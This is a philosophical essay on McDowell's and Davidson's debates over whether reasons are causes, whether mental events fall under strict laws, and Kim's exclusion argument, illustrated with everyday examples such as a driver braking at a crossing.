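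McDowell uses Wittgenstein's discussion of rules against what he considers a common prejudice, that such knowledge cannot really be rational because a rational person must be following a principle she could state. Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who has learned to add 2 but who, on reaching 1000, continues 1004, 1008, 1012 and insists that he is going on in the same way. If we give him a further rule for applying the first one, he can misapply that too. McDowell concludes that the rest of us apply rules in the same way because we share a way of living and judging. We cannot demonstrate from some neutral point outside it that we are right, even in arithmetic or logic.

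In 1985 McDowell applies this thought to interpretation. For example, an ambitious man may not understand why his sister turned down a promotion until he sees that having enough is a reason not to seek more. He has then corrected his idea of what is reasonable, and we cannot say in advance what corrections will be needed later. McDowell therefore argues that no fixed set of principles could serve as the basis for strict laws about what people think.

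The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this kind of uncodifiability "a red herring". One objection is that the brother may have learned something new about his sister without changing his standards. This often happens, but it hardly shows that people never learn what counts as a reason. A more damaging objection is that a strict law might still settle what the sister *will* do, even if no principle settles what she *ought* to do. Because people are sometimes irrational, their behaviour could follow strict laws even if the principles of reason are incomplete.

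McDowell's main point does not depend on uncodifiability. The logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if" is fully codified, and a student can test any argument in it by filling in a table. Ann's mistake involved only this logic, yet we still had to distinguish the rule she neglected from the law about sleep that she obeyed. Even a complete list of the principles of rationality would list what people ought to infer and do.

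Uncodifiability would matter to someone who hoped to build a system that copied all of human rationality, one principle at a time. Davidson says that there is no definite list of basic principles to copy. The principles he mentions can also conflict. One is to accept the hypothesis that all our evidence best supports, and another is to change as few beliefs as possible when something unexpected turns up. A doctor with four minutes to decide cannot fully satisfy both, and nothing may determine which should take priority. In that case each principle would hold only other things being equal. But this too would be a fact about what the doctor ought to think, and it would leave open whether a strict law governs what she does think.

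### Fodor's case for law

Jerry Fodor, an American philosopher of psychology, argued in 1974 that a single psychological kind may correspond to many physical kinds, much as coins, banknotes and cheques share no physical property that makes them money. He did not want to translate beliefs into physics, but in his view psychology still had genuine laws of its own, though they have exceptions. Brink points out that this makes psychology irreducible only in the way that any other science above physics is, whereas Davidson wanted a stronger kind of irreducibility. Fodor disagrees with McDowell about whether reasoning could fall outside laws of *every* kind.

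In his London Review of Books review of *Mind and World*, Fodor says that everything that happens, "our being rational included", is natural things conforming to natural laws. He therefore treats the nature of rationality as an open question for science. He accuses McDowell of deciding what a justification must be without waiting for the science, and then complaining that psychology does not provide one. Fodor thinks that science discovers the essences of things, so if rationality is essential to minds, we will learn what it is from a complete psychology. He adds that nobody has shown that the reductionist programme must fail.

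Fodor applies this to seeing a tree. Light from the tree affects the eyes and produces sensations, and the mind infers what must have caused them. McDowell objects that such a process could at best excuse the resulting belief, not justify it. Fodor asks why such an excuse is not all the justification there is. If trees reliably cause people to believe they are seeing trees, he sees no further justification that the belief needs. His argument ends with a dilemma for McDowell: justification cannot require something that never happens, and "whatever happens, happens in the realm of law".

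The review does not explain how a law-governed process could respect logic. Fodor developed an explanation from *The Language of Thought* (1975) onwards, drawing on Turing's work on computation. A machine could store strings of symbols and print a string *T* whenever it contains some string *S* and also a string made up of *S*, an arrow and *T*. The machine responds only to the shapes of the symbols, and ordinary physical laws govern every step. But suppose we read *S* as "It is Monday", the arrow as "implies" and *T* as "The museum is shut". If both stored strings are true, the string it prints is true too. The same holds for any other truths we feed it in this form, because *modus ponens* is valid. Fodor thought that human reasoning is computation of this kind over symbols in the brain. If he is right, this explains how a causal process can respect logical relations, and Loar's meagre echo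 becomes much fuller.

### What computation leaves unexplained

Brewer (1995), in *Mental Causation*, argues that it is not enough for causal relations to match rational ones. He describes a woman who knows that there are five boys in a room. A hypnotist has arranged that her next belief, whatever it is, will make her believe that there are twelve children. She sees seven girls and comes to believe that there are twelve children. Her earlier beliefs are good reasons for this one and they also cause it, yet the number just comes to her, without her working it out.

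This example is unfair to Fodor as it stands, since the hypnotised woman would have arrived at twelve even if she had seen three girls, whereas Fodor's machine is sensitive to the form of its premises. But Brewer extends the point to a hypnotist who installs the right belief every time. The woman's beliefs would then follow the steps of a valid argument, but she would still experience them as a series of hunches. Someone who follows an argument has some sense of why she is right to accept its conclusion, and this sense is part of what moves her to accept it. Pietroski (1996) makes a similar point with Sherlock Holmes, who judges at the scene of a death that a snake killed the victim. Watson has seen the same things, and he changes his mind when he sees Holmes's reasons.

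This sense of being right is hard to explain. It cannot always be knowledge of a stated rule, because the thinker would need a further rule for applying that one, and so on. At some point she must proceed without consulting a further rule, as Fodor's machine does. Brewer thinks there is a third possibility between consulting a rule and having a blind inclination, but he works it out only for perception and leaves deduction for another occasion. Fodor could fairly reply that this third possibility, once properly described, may turn out to be a more elaborate computation.

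A better reply accepts Fodor's appeal to computation. Suppose a worn part makes the machine print "The museum is open". The laws of electricity explain this output just as well as they explained the correct one. To call it a mistake, we have to assume that the machine was supposed to follow *modus ponens*, which doesn't follow from any law of electricity. With a machine, we can appeal to what its builders intended, but Fodor needs an equivalent for people. Some philosophers look for it in biological function, which Macdonald thinks science can accommodate without relying on laws alone. Computation explains how a physical thing *can* do what logic requires, but it doesn't explain why logic requires it. Ann's brother relied on that requirement when he concluded that the museum was shut.

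Fodor is right that nobody has ruled out strict laws linking beliefs with physical states, and Davidson's first four steps remain unproved. McDowell's last three steps are unaffected, because they are compatible with whatever laws psychologists discover about how people reason. They also weaken Fodor's most pointed question, "How can what is not in the realm of law make anything happen?" The question assumes that if we explain the brother's conclusion by his reasons, we must deny that laws also cover his drawing it.

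## Can the same event be explained in both ways?

If laws of the brain also cover the inference that Ann's brother drew about the museum, the same event has two explanations, and we can accept both. On McDowell's reading, Descartes did not see this possibility.

Descartes mistook a difference between two sets of concepts for a division within what science studies. McDowell calls the immaterial mind that Descartes posited "magic, masquerading as the science of a weird subject matter".

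In other cases, people easily apply such different concepts to the same thing. A solicitor can recognise a sheet of paper as a will, and a chemist can describe the same sheet as cellulose and ink. Chemists have no use for the concept of a will, but nobody infers that the will and the sheet are two things. The example shows only that two sets of concepts can apply to one thing, not that this is always possible. "Prime" and "sour" also belong to different sets, and nothing is both. It takes further argument to show that a free act is also an event that laws cover.

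### McDowell's reply to Greenberg and Willaschek

McDowell faced this question at the 1999 Münster colloquium, where Sean Greenberg and Marcus Willaschek pressed him on Kant's Third Antinomy. The papers appear in Willaschek's volume. Kant offered a proof that there must be free causes and another that everything in the world happens according to laws of nature. He kept both conclusions by locating freedom outside nature, in a side of the person we never observe, and he treated the character we do observe as its effect and sign. McDowell wants freedom inside nature, and he makes room for it by denying that nature is the same as the realm of law.

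Greenberg and Willaschek reply that this reverses Kant's problem. Kant began with a lawful nature and had to find a place for freedom. McDowell begins with a nature that has room for freedom, which leads them to ask, "Will natural law then have to go?" He has to explain how such a nature can still be lawful.

McDowell answers that they use the phrase "nature as a realm of law" in two senses. It can mean that to be natural *is* to conform to law, in which case nothing natural could be free, or just that nature contains events that conform to law. He rejects only the first claim, so he can still accept the laws of planetary motion. This seems right, just as someone can deny that flying makes a thing a bird without doubting that sparrows fly.

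He then adds that any occurrence that conforms to law does so *under a description*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* gives the example of a bomb explosion that causes a bridge to collapse and is also the most newsworthy event of the day. An engineer could bring the explosion under laws about pressure and steel, but no law connects newsworthy events with collapsing bridges. The most newsworthy event of the day still caused the collapse, because it *was* the explosion. One event causes another however we describe them, but an explanation works only if we describe the events in suitable terms.

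The same is true of the driver's braking, which the physiologist and the passenger describe in different terms. McDowell holds that placing freedom in nature means only insisting that some natural events have descriptions like the passenger's, and this casts no doubt on the physiologist's description.

McDowell has not yet said how many events have a description that brings them under a law, and he considers two answers. Davidson's answer is that every event has such a description, and that some events, including our actions, also have descriptions that show a person responding to reasons. McDowell calls this a domestication of Kant, because Davidson replaces Kant's two realms with two vocabularies. The other answer is that laws cover only some of what happens. McDowell does not choose between these answers in Münster, but he sees problems with both.

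### Anomalous monism

Davidson begins and ends "Mental Events" with passages from Kant on freedom. He says that his own problem is Kant's, with mental events in place of human actions and anomaly (freedom from law) in place of freedom. His solution is *anomalous monism*, the view that every mental event is a physical event, but no strict laws cover mental events when they are described as mental.

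1. Some mental events cause physical events, or have physical causes.
2. Whenever one event causes another, a strict law covers the two of them under some description.
3. No strict law describes events in mental terms.
4. So when a mental event causes a physical event, or the other way round, the law that covers them describes both in other terms.
5. Only physics has the terms that strict laws require.
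6. So a mental event that causes a physical event, or has a physical cause, has a physical description, and is therefore a physical event.

Davidson illustrates the first premise with the sinking of the battleship *Bismarck*. If someone sank it, then his perceptions, calculations and decisions made his body move, and those movements led to the sinking. In perception, causation runs in the opposite direction. If a man sees a ship approaching, the ship has caused him to believe that it is there.

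Davidson simply assumes the second premise in 1970, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he later tried to justify it.

The third premise claims more than Davidson's argument about revising our interpretations could show. If that argument works, it rules out strict laws linking thoughts with physical states, but not strict laws linking thoughts with other thoughts. Davidson replies that so much affects the mind from outside that any law stated in purely mental terms would have exceptions. For example, a man might decide to post a letter, then forget about it because of a knock on the head.

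Davidson expects physics to form a closed system in which physicists can correct a rough law by adding further *physical* conditions. We can also improve the generalisation that drivers brake when they see someone on a crossing, by adding "unless they are drunk" or "unless they faint", but to make it exact we would have to stop talking about drivers and what they see. Davidson thinks the rough generalisation still gives us good reason to believe that seeing the man caused *this* driver to brake, and that some exact law, in words we don't have, covers the case. So we can know what caused an action without knowing the exact law.

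The conclusion concerns individual events. The driver's decision is the same event as some physical event, presumably in her brain, but another driver's decision to brake could be a physically quite different event. Earlier philosophers had generally supposed that we would have to discover regular correlations between kinds of thought and kinds of brain process before we had any reason to identify one with the other. Davidson instead argues that *because* no strict laws connect the two kinds, the law that covers the driver's decision must be physical, and so the decision must be a physical event. He admits that this proves the identity only conditionally, since he assumes the first two premises and his case for the third may not convince everyone.

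Davidson counts an event as mental if we can pick it out in mental terms, and he sees that this test includes too many events. Suppose two distant stars collide just as Jones notices a pencil starting to roll across his desk. We can pick out the collision as the one that happened when Jones noticed the pencil, so it passes Davidson's test. He doesn't mind, because he wants to show that all mental events are physical, and including a few extra events doesn't weaken that claim.

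### McDowell's doubt about strict laws

McDowell accepts that mental events have physical causes and effects, and that no strict laws cover them as mental. He objects to the second premise. *Causality in a McDowellian World* (McKay 2014) collects several of his scattered remarks on it. In one, McDowell says that we learn what it is for one thing to cause another at our mothers' knees, when we learn about dropping, breaking, denting and wetting, and that he sees no need for a theory of causation. In a reply to the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami, he calls Davidson's monism a mistake and blames it on the idea that a thought can have causes and effects only if we could redescribe it in the terms of natural science.

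The appeal to what children learn is weaker than it looks. A child who knocks over the milk knows that she made it spill without knowing any laws, but Davidson agrees that people usually know causes this way. He claims only that there is a law. The usual reason for thinking so is that we need laws to tell causes from coincidences. Day regularly comes before night without causing it, whereas a fall in temperature below zero makes water freeze, and many philosophers hold that only the second regularity instantiates a law. This is a reason to connect causal regularities with laws, but it gives much less support to the claim that every individual case of causation falls under an exceptionless law.

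McDowell is therefore entitled to doubt the premise, and without it Davidson's argument fails. We would still know that the driver's decision caused the pedal to go down and that no strict law mentions decisions, but we could not infer that her decision has a physical description. This removes Davidson's reason for monism, but it does not establish what McDowell told Bilgrami, that monism is false.

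Church (2006), in *Locating the Space of Reasons*, attributes a further argument to McDowell. Rational relations help to make a mental state the state it is. The belief that the museum is shut, for example, would not be that belief if it had no bearing on whether to take the bus there. Lawful relations could therefore never fully determine which state it is. Davidson could accept this and still hold that mental events are physical events that fall under physical laws. Similarly, a sheet of paper is a will only because of legal rules about witnesses and signatures, which chemists could not discover by examining its fibres, but it burns in the same way as other paper.

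Bilgrami finds it odd that McDowell uses the same notion of cause for actions as for the rest of nature but drops its link with laws only for actions. McDowell would presumably reply that the link was never part of the notion, and that scientists *discovered* laws behind many of the things we already knew how to cause. This reply leaves open whether a reason can cause anything without such a law.

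### Is an act free if a law covers it?

In Münster McDowell raised a different worry about Davidson's picture. If laws cover all our actions under some descriptions, he asked, how can the actions count as free "simply on the ground" that laws don't cover them under other descriptions? Davidson's example of colliding stars shows that this is a good question. No law covers the collision when we describe it as the one that happened just as Jones noticed the pencil, but that doesn't make the collision free.

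Davidson describes freedom from strict psychological laws as a necessary condition of seeing an action as autonomous, but he does not say that it is sufficient. He also says at the outset that freedom might not conflict with determinism at all. In the driver's case, the description that the laws do not cover also shows her acting for a reason, whereas stars do not act for reasons.

Some people will think that this is still not enough, and they can argue from another part of Davidson's view. He holds that two events alike in every physical respect cannot differ in any mental respect. Suppose that the physical state of the world an hour earlier, together with the laws, settled every physical event at the crossing. If the driver had decided to drive on, something physical would have had to be different, so given how things stood an hour before, she could not have decided to. Anyone who thinks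 that a free agent must have more than one future open to her will conclude that the driver was not free, however sensible her reasons were. Others think it is enough for freedom that she braked because she saw reason to, and would have done something else if she had seen reason to do that, so they will say she was fully free.

McDowell does not take sides. He says that when we conceive an event as conforming to law we do not, in doing so, conceive it as involving freedom. This might mean only that we cannot think of the braking in both ways at once, much as the chemist does not think about inheritance while analysing the ink. In that case, Davidson could still be right that the same event can be explained in both ways. But if McDowell were sure he meant only this, he would have had no reason to ask how actions that also conform to law could count as free.

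McDowell suggests that the simplest way out is to deny that laws cover everything. But he admits that we then seem to need to say more about how free acts are related to law-governed events, especially since it is so plausible that laws govern at least the "sub-personal machinery" that makes thought and action possible. *Sub-personal* processes go on in parts of a person, such as her nerves, and are not things that she does. In the driver's case, nerve impulses contracted her calf, and her calf pushed the pedal. If laws cover those events and everything in her brain that led up to them, it is hard to say which event the laws did not cover. One could claim that something in her brain obeyed no law, but physiologists would want to test that claim. Or one could claim that her braking was a different event from anything that happened in her nerves and muscles. McDowell makes neither claim in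 Münster and does not pursue the question further.

### Two kinds of happenings

A few years later McDowell was less cautious. In a reply to Graham Macdonald, quoted by McKay, he says he is "quite happy to suppose there are two kinds of happenings in nature". He thinks natural law covers one kind but doesn't cover happenings of the other kind, "because freedom is operative in them". This is awkward for anyone who reads him as distinguishing two kinds of understanding rather than two kinds of thing.

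McDowell says this is a distinction and not a dualism, because it does not require two kinds of substance. The driver who brakes freely is the same animal whose heart beats as hearts generally do, so McDowell has not gone back to Descartes's immaterial mind. But he does divide events into two kinds. Davidson sorts theories of mind by asking whether strict laws link mental with physical events, and whether mental events *are* physical events. Descartes would answer no to both, and McDowell now seems to as well.

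McKay objects that this would make the same thing subject to two sorts of cause, some that follow laws and some that don't. When a man lifts a glass, gravity pulls it down according to a law, but no law would govern his moving it up. McKay cites Ansgar Beckermann's complaint that physics would become a science with "some general laws and a whole bunch of exceptions".

McDowell wrote in an email to McKay in May 2012 that the glass's getting to be where it is can figure both in science and in our talk about what people do. He saw no pressing need to suppose that a microphysical explanation of the glass's position would exclude an explanation that mentions the man's raising it. This is sensible, but it means that laws may cover the movement of the glass. Only the man's *raising* it would then fall outside them. If his raising it is the same event as some movement of his arm, and laws cover that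 movement, then they also cover the raising under another description, and McDowell is back to Davidson's view. If it is a different event, there are two events where most people would count one.

McKay proposes something in between. He thinks processes in the body and its surroundings *constitute* an action without being identical with it, much as bronze constitutes a statue. The statue and the bronze occupy the same place, but a sculptor can melt the statue down and still have the bronze. On this view the physiologist and the passenger are not, strictly speaking, explaining the same event, though they are not explaining two separate events either. McKay has to say more about constitution than McDowell would like, since McDowell generally tries to remove the need for such theories.

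One can accept McDowell's contrast between two ways of understanding without accepting his claim that there are two kinds of events. The passenger's explanation shows what the driver had reason to do, and it would show this just as well if a law covered every movement of her leg. McDowell has other motives for thinking that freedom keeps some events outside the laws, but the difference between the explanations does not support that view.

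### Facts that seem to fall on both sides

In *Mind and World*, McDowell says that nothing lies outside the conceptual. An astronomer's beliefs about Mars are true or false because of how things are with Mars, and the planet's position can count for or against them only if it belongs in the space of reasons. But McDowell also says that the realm of law is "devoid of meaning", and that we should not look for meaning in the movement of the planets as we look for it in a text. So the position of Mars seems to be both inside the space of reasons and outside it.

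Ho, in *Naturalism and the Space of Reasons in Mind and World* (2014), argues that McDowell uses the phrase "space of reasons" in two senses. In the wide sense it covers the whole conceptual sphere, which includes everything that thought can take in, even planets. In the narrow sense it covers only what has meaning, such as texts and the things people do. Mars can therefore be in the space of reasons in the wide sense and outside it in the narrow sense without contradiction. The evidence for this reading is good, because McDowell says in a single passage both that the realm of law is not external to the conceptual and that its elements are not linked by the relations that make up the space of reasons.

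Ho hopes the distinction will also protect McDowell from critics who accuse him of cutting nature in two, since both halves would belong to the conceptual sphere and so have something in common. But Ho is puzzled that McDowell never gave these critics this answer, and concedes that the split might reappear within the wide space. The concession seems right, since Descartes could think about both bodies and souls, and this did not help him say how they were related.

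A footnote that McKay quotes from *Mind and World* suggests a better way to understand the two senses. McDowell says that relations of justification link our *depictions* of nature but not the things we depict. The astronomer's belief about where Mars was last night supports her belief about where it will be tonight. But Mars's position last night does not justify its position tonight, because a planet has no reasons for going anywhere.

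We can therefore ask two questions about anything that happens: whether it can give someone a reason, and whether it happened because someone had a reason. The position of Mars can give the astronomer a reason for a belief, though Mars had no reason to be there. The driver's braking gives the man on the crossing a reason to keep walking, and she also had a reason to brake. Roughly, the wide sense goes with the first question and the narrow sense with the second. The second question separates the braking from the planet's motion, but this distinction need only be like the one between wills and other sheets of paper, all of which a chemist could analyse.

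Michael Friedman, whose objection Church reports, thinks that McDowell treats two of Kant's ideas as one: that the understanding gives the world we perceive its lawful order, and that reason frees our actions from causal law. Church replies on McDowell's behalf that both depend on the ability to step back and ask whether one ought to believe or do something. An animal that could ask this about its beliefs could also ask it about its actions. This explains why McDowell discusses perception and action together, but it does not show that the motion of Mars can be explained by reasons.

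Church raises a difficulty of her own, about a growing flame. A woman who sees that a flame is growing has a reason to believe that it is, and perhaps to fetch water. Laws connect the same fact to facts about oxygen and heat. If it were not the same fact, what people see could never support a law about flames. Church concludes that one fact can belong both in the space of reasons and in the realm of law, and so far she is surely right. A fact that we explain by law can give someone a reason, even though the flame had no reason to grow.

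Church goes on to claim that relations of both sorts make the fact what it is, and she compares it with a blush. A reddening of the cheeks is a blush only if blood flows into the skin and the person is thinking about how others see her. Church thinks it would be misguided to separate the lawful part of a blush from the rational part. We can agree that there is only one thing in the woman's cheeks without accepting that we need both relations to describe it. A hollow in the sand is a footprint only if a foot made it, but we can also describe it as three centimetres deep and work out when the tide will fill it. Likewise, a physiologist can describe the blush as a widening of blood vessels and look for laws that cover both it and the flush of someone who has just run for a bus.

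## Are reasons causes?

McDowell thinks that the driver braked *because* she wanted to spare the man, and that this "because" is causal. He therefore rejects many readers' summary of his contrast as one between reasons and causes, on which the physiologist tells us what made the driver's foot go down and the passenger tells us only why braking was sensible.

Some of McDowell's own wording encourages the mistake. In a phrase McKay quotes from *Mind and World*, he complains that if the world merely causes our beliefs, we have "exculpations where we wanted justifications". The word "merely" matters, because a driver who sees a red light may both have a reason to believe that it is red and be caused to believe it.

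### McDowell's footnote on causes

In a footnote to *Mind and World*, McDowell gives two objections to Rorty's contrast between the space of reasons and a "space of causes". Huei-Ying Cheng quotes both in *Cogito and Homo sapiens* (2008).

One comes from Bertrand Russell's essay "On the Notion of Cause" (1913). McDowell says that "something like the idea of law-governed processes" should replace causation as the principle by which science organises the world. Russell had in mind sciences like astronomy. An astronomer who knows the positions and velocities of the planets tonight can use the law of gravitation to calculate equally well where they will be in a year and where they were a year ago. Nothing in the equations marks the earlier positions as causes of the later ones.

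This point holds better for astronomy than for physiology. Physiologists say that nerve impulses make muscles contract, and doctors spend much of their time looking for causes. But McDowell can admit this, because his other objection does not depend on Russell. That objection is that Rorty's phrase wrongly implies that we find causal connections only when we are *not* thinking in terms of reasons. In the footnote he says cautiously that "reasons might be causes". He was more definite in Münster, where, as McKay reports, he followed Davidson in taking explanations by reasons to be "a species of causal explanations".

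Paul Bartha and Steven Savitt, whose objection Cheng discusses, overlook this. They argue that because our capacity to respond to reasons interacts with our physical surroundings, it must belong to the realm of law as well as to the space of reasons, and that McDowell's separation of the two therefore collapses. Cheng replies that they have treated the realm of law as if it were a space of causes. The reply is fair, because if a red light can cause a belief without a law that covers the two as such, the interaction alone does not put the belief in the realm of law.

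The footnote removes an obstacle to treating reasons as causes, but it does not show that they are causes. McDowell relies on an argument by Davidson to show that. The argument is easiest to understand as an answer to a question that Dray and Hempel left open.

### What Dray and Hempel left out

In *Laws and Explanation in History* (1957), Dray takes an example from the historian G. M. Trevelyan. In the summer of 1688 Louis XIV of France stopped putting military pressure on Holland, which freed William of Orange to invade England. Trevelyan explains that Louis expected a landing to start a long civil war in England, which would let him conquer Europe at his leisure. For Dray, this explains the decision by showing that it was the thing to do, given what Louis expected and wanted, and the historian needs no law about what kings do.

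Hempel replied that this shows only that the decision was sensible, so he added the premises that Louis was a rational agent at the time and that any rational agent in such a situation will do this sort of thing, or very probably will. He thought of rationality as a disposition, like brittleness, which is a disposition to break when struck. We can infer what Louis did from these premises, and the explanation again relies on a general statement about what happens.

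Hempel was right that something was missing, but his premises supply only part of it. Suppose that Louis was rational, that his expectations about England made it sensible to relax the pressure, and that he did relax it. He might still have done so only because he was short of money. Hempel's explanation would then give the wrong reason, even though everything in it was true.

### Davidson's argument of 1963

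Davidson made this gap central in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). A person can have a reason for an action and perform the action, he says, and "yet this reason not be the reason why he did it". We must add that the person acted *because* he had the reason, and Davidson could find no way to understand this "because" except as causal. On his view, when the driver sees both the man and a police car, her operative reason for braking is whichever one caused her to brake. Strictly, the cause is an event that gave her the reason, such as her noticing the man.

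McKay finds a further argument in the paper and quotes William Child's version of it. An explanation of an action explains why something happened, only causal explanations can do that, so explanations of actions are causal. This argument would apply even if the driver had only one reason. But anyone who thinks that reasons explain without causing will reject its second premise, so the case for reasons being causes must rest mainly on the argument about competing reasons.

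Davidson was arguing against a consensus. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many philosophers at the time thought that even "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" did not give a cause of Gilbert's kneeling. In *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, Speaks (2004) lists two of the objections Davidson had to answer.

One argument against treating reasons as causes was that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect, whereas wanting to turn on the light and turning on the light are connected in meaning. Davidson replied that such connections hold between descriptions of events, not between the events themselves. If a spark caused a fire, we can describe the spark as "the cause of the fire". It is then true by definition that the cause of the fire caused the fire, but the spark and the fire are still distinct events, and the first still caused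 the second.

The other objection was that people usually know their own reasons without gathering evidence, whereas we discover causes by observation. Davidson answered that people can be wrong about their reasons. Suppose you want to save Charlie pain and also want him out of the way. You may be mistaken about which of these motives moved you. Psychologists have since produced many such mistakes in experiments. If you can be mistaken, something other than your own account determines which motive you acted on, and it is natural to think that it is the one that caused your action.

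Opponents of the causal view have tried to explain which reason an agent acted on without mentioning causes. Carl Ginet proposes that the agent's intention at the time picks out the reason. If a driver brakes intending *by doing so* to spare a man, then she brakes for his sake, whether or not her wish to spare him caused anything. But the same problem seems to arise for the intention. A driver who is frightened of the police may also form the flattering intention to spare the man, and we can ask whether that intention had anything to do with her braking.

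*Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* makes a better objection. To explain why the driver acted on one reason *rather than* the other, Davidson has to say that one moved her more strongly, but philosophers who deny that reasons are causes can say this too. They can use the words, but it is hard to see what it means for her concern for the man to be stronger than her fear of a fine if it doesn't mean that her concern had more influence on what she did.

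### The climber who lets go

Davidson soon saw that acting for a reason requires more than that the reason cause what one does. In "Freedom to Act" (1973) he imagines a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he realises that loosening his hold could rid him of both. This thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen and the other man falls. His belief and desire gave him a reason to let go and caused his grip to loosen, but he did not let go for that reason, or even intentionally.

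Davidson's paper also contains an easier case. A man shoots at his enemy and misses by a long way, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. We can say that he did not kill his enemy intentionally because events did not follow his plan. That explanation doesn't work for the climber, who has not made a plan and whose hands do exactly what he was thinking of doing.

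Davidson accepted that a reason must cause the action "in the right way" but despaired of spelling out what that way is. *On deviant causal chains* asks whether we need a general criterion. For everyday purposes we probably do not, since anyone who hears the story can tell that the climber did not act. But a philosopher who hopes to define acting for a reason in terms of causes alone does need one.

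In Brewer's retelling, what goes wrong is that the climber's thoughts loosen her grip, but their being *reasons* for letting go plays no part in this. Equally frightening thoughts that counted against letting go would have had the same effect. If she had thought with horror of her partner's children, for example, her hands might have loosened just the same. By contrast, the driver would have taken her foot off the pedal if she had realised that braking would throw her car into the man.

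This helps McDowell, because to say how a reason must cause an action, we have had to mention that the action responds to what the reason supports. So even if every explanation by reasons is causal, we cannot get one by starting with a cause and adding that it happened to be a reason. Davidson's argument shows that a reason must cause an action as well as support it to explain it, and his example of the climber shows that the causing and the supporting must also be connected.

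### The exclusion argument

If the driver's wish moved the pedal, it seems to compete with her nerves and muscles, which moved it too. Kim made this worry into the best-known objection to the view that mental causes are real but irreducible. McKay sets it out in a version by Jens Harbecke, as four plausible claims that cannot all be true:

1. Mental events cause physical events.
2. Any physical event that has a cause at a given time has a complete physical cause at that time.
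3. Mental events are not identical with physical events.
4. Physical events do not regularly have two separate causes, each sufficient for the effect.

Suppose the driver's decision caused the pedal to go down. By the second claim, something physical at that moment, presumably in her brain, was already sufficient to move it. By the third claim, this physical cause was not her decision. So the pedal's movement had two sufficient causes, and since the same reasoning applies to everything anyone does, the fourth claim is false. If we keep the second, third and fourth claims, we have to conclude that her decision did nothing to move the pedal.

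Two bullets may occasionally hit a victim at the same moment, each of them enough to kill him. Kim objects that if all our actions were like this, each cause would have been enough without the other. The driver's decision would then have pushed the pedal down, as if by telekinesis, even if nothing had happened in her brain.

Davidson avoids the problem by denying the third claim, since on his anomalous monism the decision *is* a physical event. But many critics think the problem then returns in another form. In Fred Dretske's example, a soprano sings a high note and shatters a glass. The note is part of a word, but the word's meaning has nothing to do with why the glass breaks. If the driver's decision moves the pedal only because of its physical features, then the fact that it was a decision to spare someone may be equally irrelevant. Hornsby notes that there is a whole literature on whether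 Davidson makes the mind *epiphenomenal*, which means it has no effects. According to McKay, McDowell himself raises the difficulty in *Mind and World*.

Davidson answers that events cause what they cause however we describe them, so it makes no sense to say that an event was a cause "as physical" but not "as mental". Brian McLaughlin (1993) shows that the second claim does not follow from the first. A ten-pound parcel weighs less than an eleven-pound parcel however we describe them, but it weighs less because it weighs ten pounds, not because it is wrapped in brown paper. Likewise, we can ask which features of the decision made it move the pedal, and Davidson has not shown that its being a decision was among them.

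McDowell cannot use Davidson's solution, because he rejects the identity of mental and physical events. In his reply to Bilgrami, he also says that mental items are causes "in their own right", which commits him to the first claim. McKay reports that McDowell told him in March 2012 that he accepts the second, which is hard to reconcile with his remark that some happenings are not subject to natural law. So it looks as though McDowell must reject the fourth claim and say that every action has two sufficient causes. McKay doubts that McDowell sees it this way, and thinks he would more probably agree with the British philosopher Jennifer Hornsby that there is no problem to solve.

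### Hornsby on the everyday idea of a cause

Hornsby compares people who worry about mental causation with a physicist who says that there are no tables, only particles and empty space. The physicist finds no tables because he has adopted a point of view from which they do not appear. Similarly, someone who describes the driver as a system of nerves and muscles will not find her reasons. We say that the ball broke the window and that the driver's fear of hurting someone made her brake, and Hornsby thinks we use the same notion of cause in both cases. In her view, our understanding of people does not require a strict law behind every cause, and philosophers add that requirement from outside.

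This is a good reply to anyone who denies that the driver's wish was a cause merely because there are no strict laws about wishes, but it is less good as a reply to Kim. There are no laws in the exclusion argument, and we can see its force in everyday life. McKay points out that even without any science, people know that they can move things around them only by pushing and pulling with their bodies. The same pedal is visible from both of Hornsby's points of view. Once we accept that the driver's leg pushed it down, we can reasonably ask what her wish contributed.

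### Causes as what makes a difference

The answer depends on what we mean by a cause. The philosopher of science James Woodward defends an *interventionist* account in *Making Things Happen* (2003). Roughly, one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second, at least in some circumstances. The change must be an *intervention*, meaning that it may affect the second only through the first. For example, a falling barometer does not cause a storm, because pushing the needle down by hand would not bring one on.

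This account gives Davidson's "because" a definite meaning. Four drivers who all brake in the actual situation might respond differently from one another if we changed what they saw by emptying the crossing or replacing the police car with a taxi.

| Man on crossing? | Police car? | Driver A | Driver B | Driver C | Driver D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | brakes | brakes | brakes | brakes |
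| Yes | No | brakes | drives on | brakes | drives on |
| No | Yes | drives on | brakes | brakes | drives on |
| No | No | drives on | drives on | drives on | drives on |

Driver A brakes for the man and Driver B brakes to avoid a fine. Driver C would brake for either reason alone, while Driver D needs both. We cannot tell the four drivers apart in the first row, but they differ in what they would have done in the other rows. Driver C is a slightly awkward case, because she still brakes if we remove either the man or the police car. Woodward's account lets us remove the police car first and then check whether the man's presence makes a difference to whether she brakes, which it does.

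Driver C may have braked for both reasons, or she may have braked only for the man and not thought of the police, though she would have if he had not been there. The table does not settle which, and we would need to know more about what went through her mind to decide. But it does show how a reason can make a difference without any strict law. The pattern only has to hold for this driver over a modest range of changes, and need not hold if she is drunk or for anybody else.

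The same idea weakens the exclusion argument. Suppose, much too simply, that the driver's brain can be in one of four states. In states 1 and 2 she believes that a man is on the crossing, and she brakes. In states 3 and 4 she believes that it is empty, and she drives on. She is actually in state 1. If we had put her in state 2 instead, she would still have braked. Changing her belief would have meant putting her in state 3 or 4, and she would have driven on. So her belief made a difference to whether she braked, but the detail that distinguishes state 1 from state 2 did not. Her brain state is also a cause, since she would not have braked if we had changed it to state 3. But the belief and the brain state do not compete as the two bullets do, because we cannot remove the brain state and leave the belief to act by itself.

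Michael Baumgartner objects that for this reason we cannot intervene on the belief. Any change to the belief also changes the brain, and the change in the brain may be what alters the movement. Woodward replies that we should hold fixed the other causes of an effect, but not whatever makes up the cause we are testing. This seems reasonable, since we can test whether a high temperature melts butter without having to keep the motion of the molecules the same as we raise the temperature.

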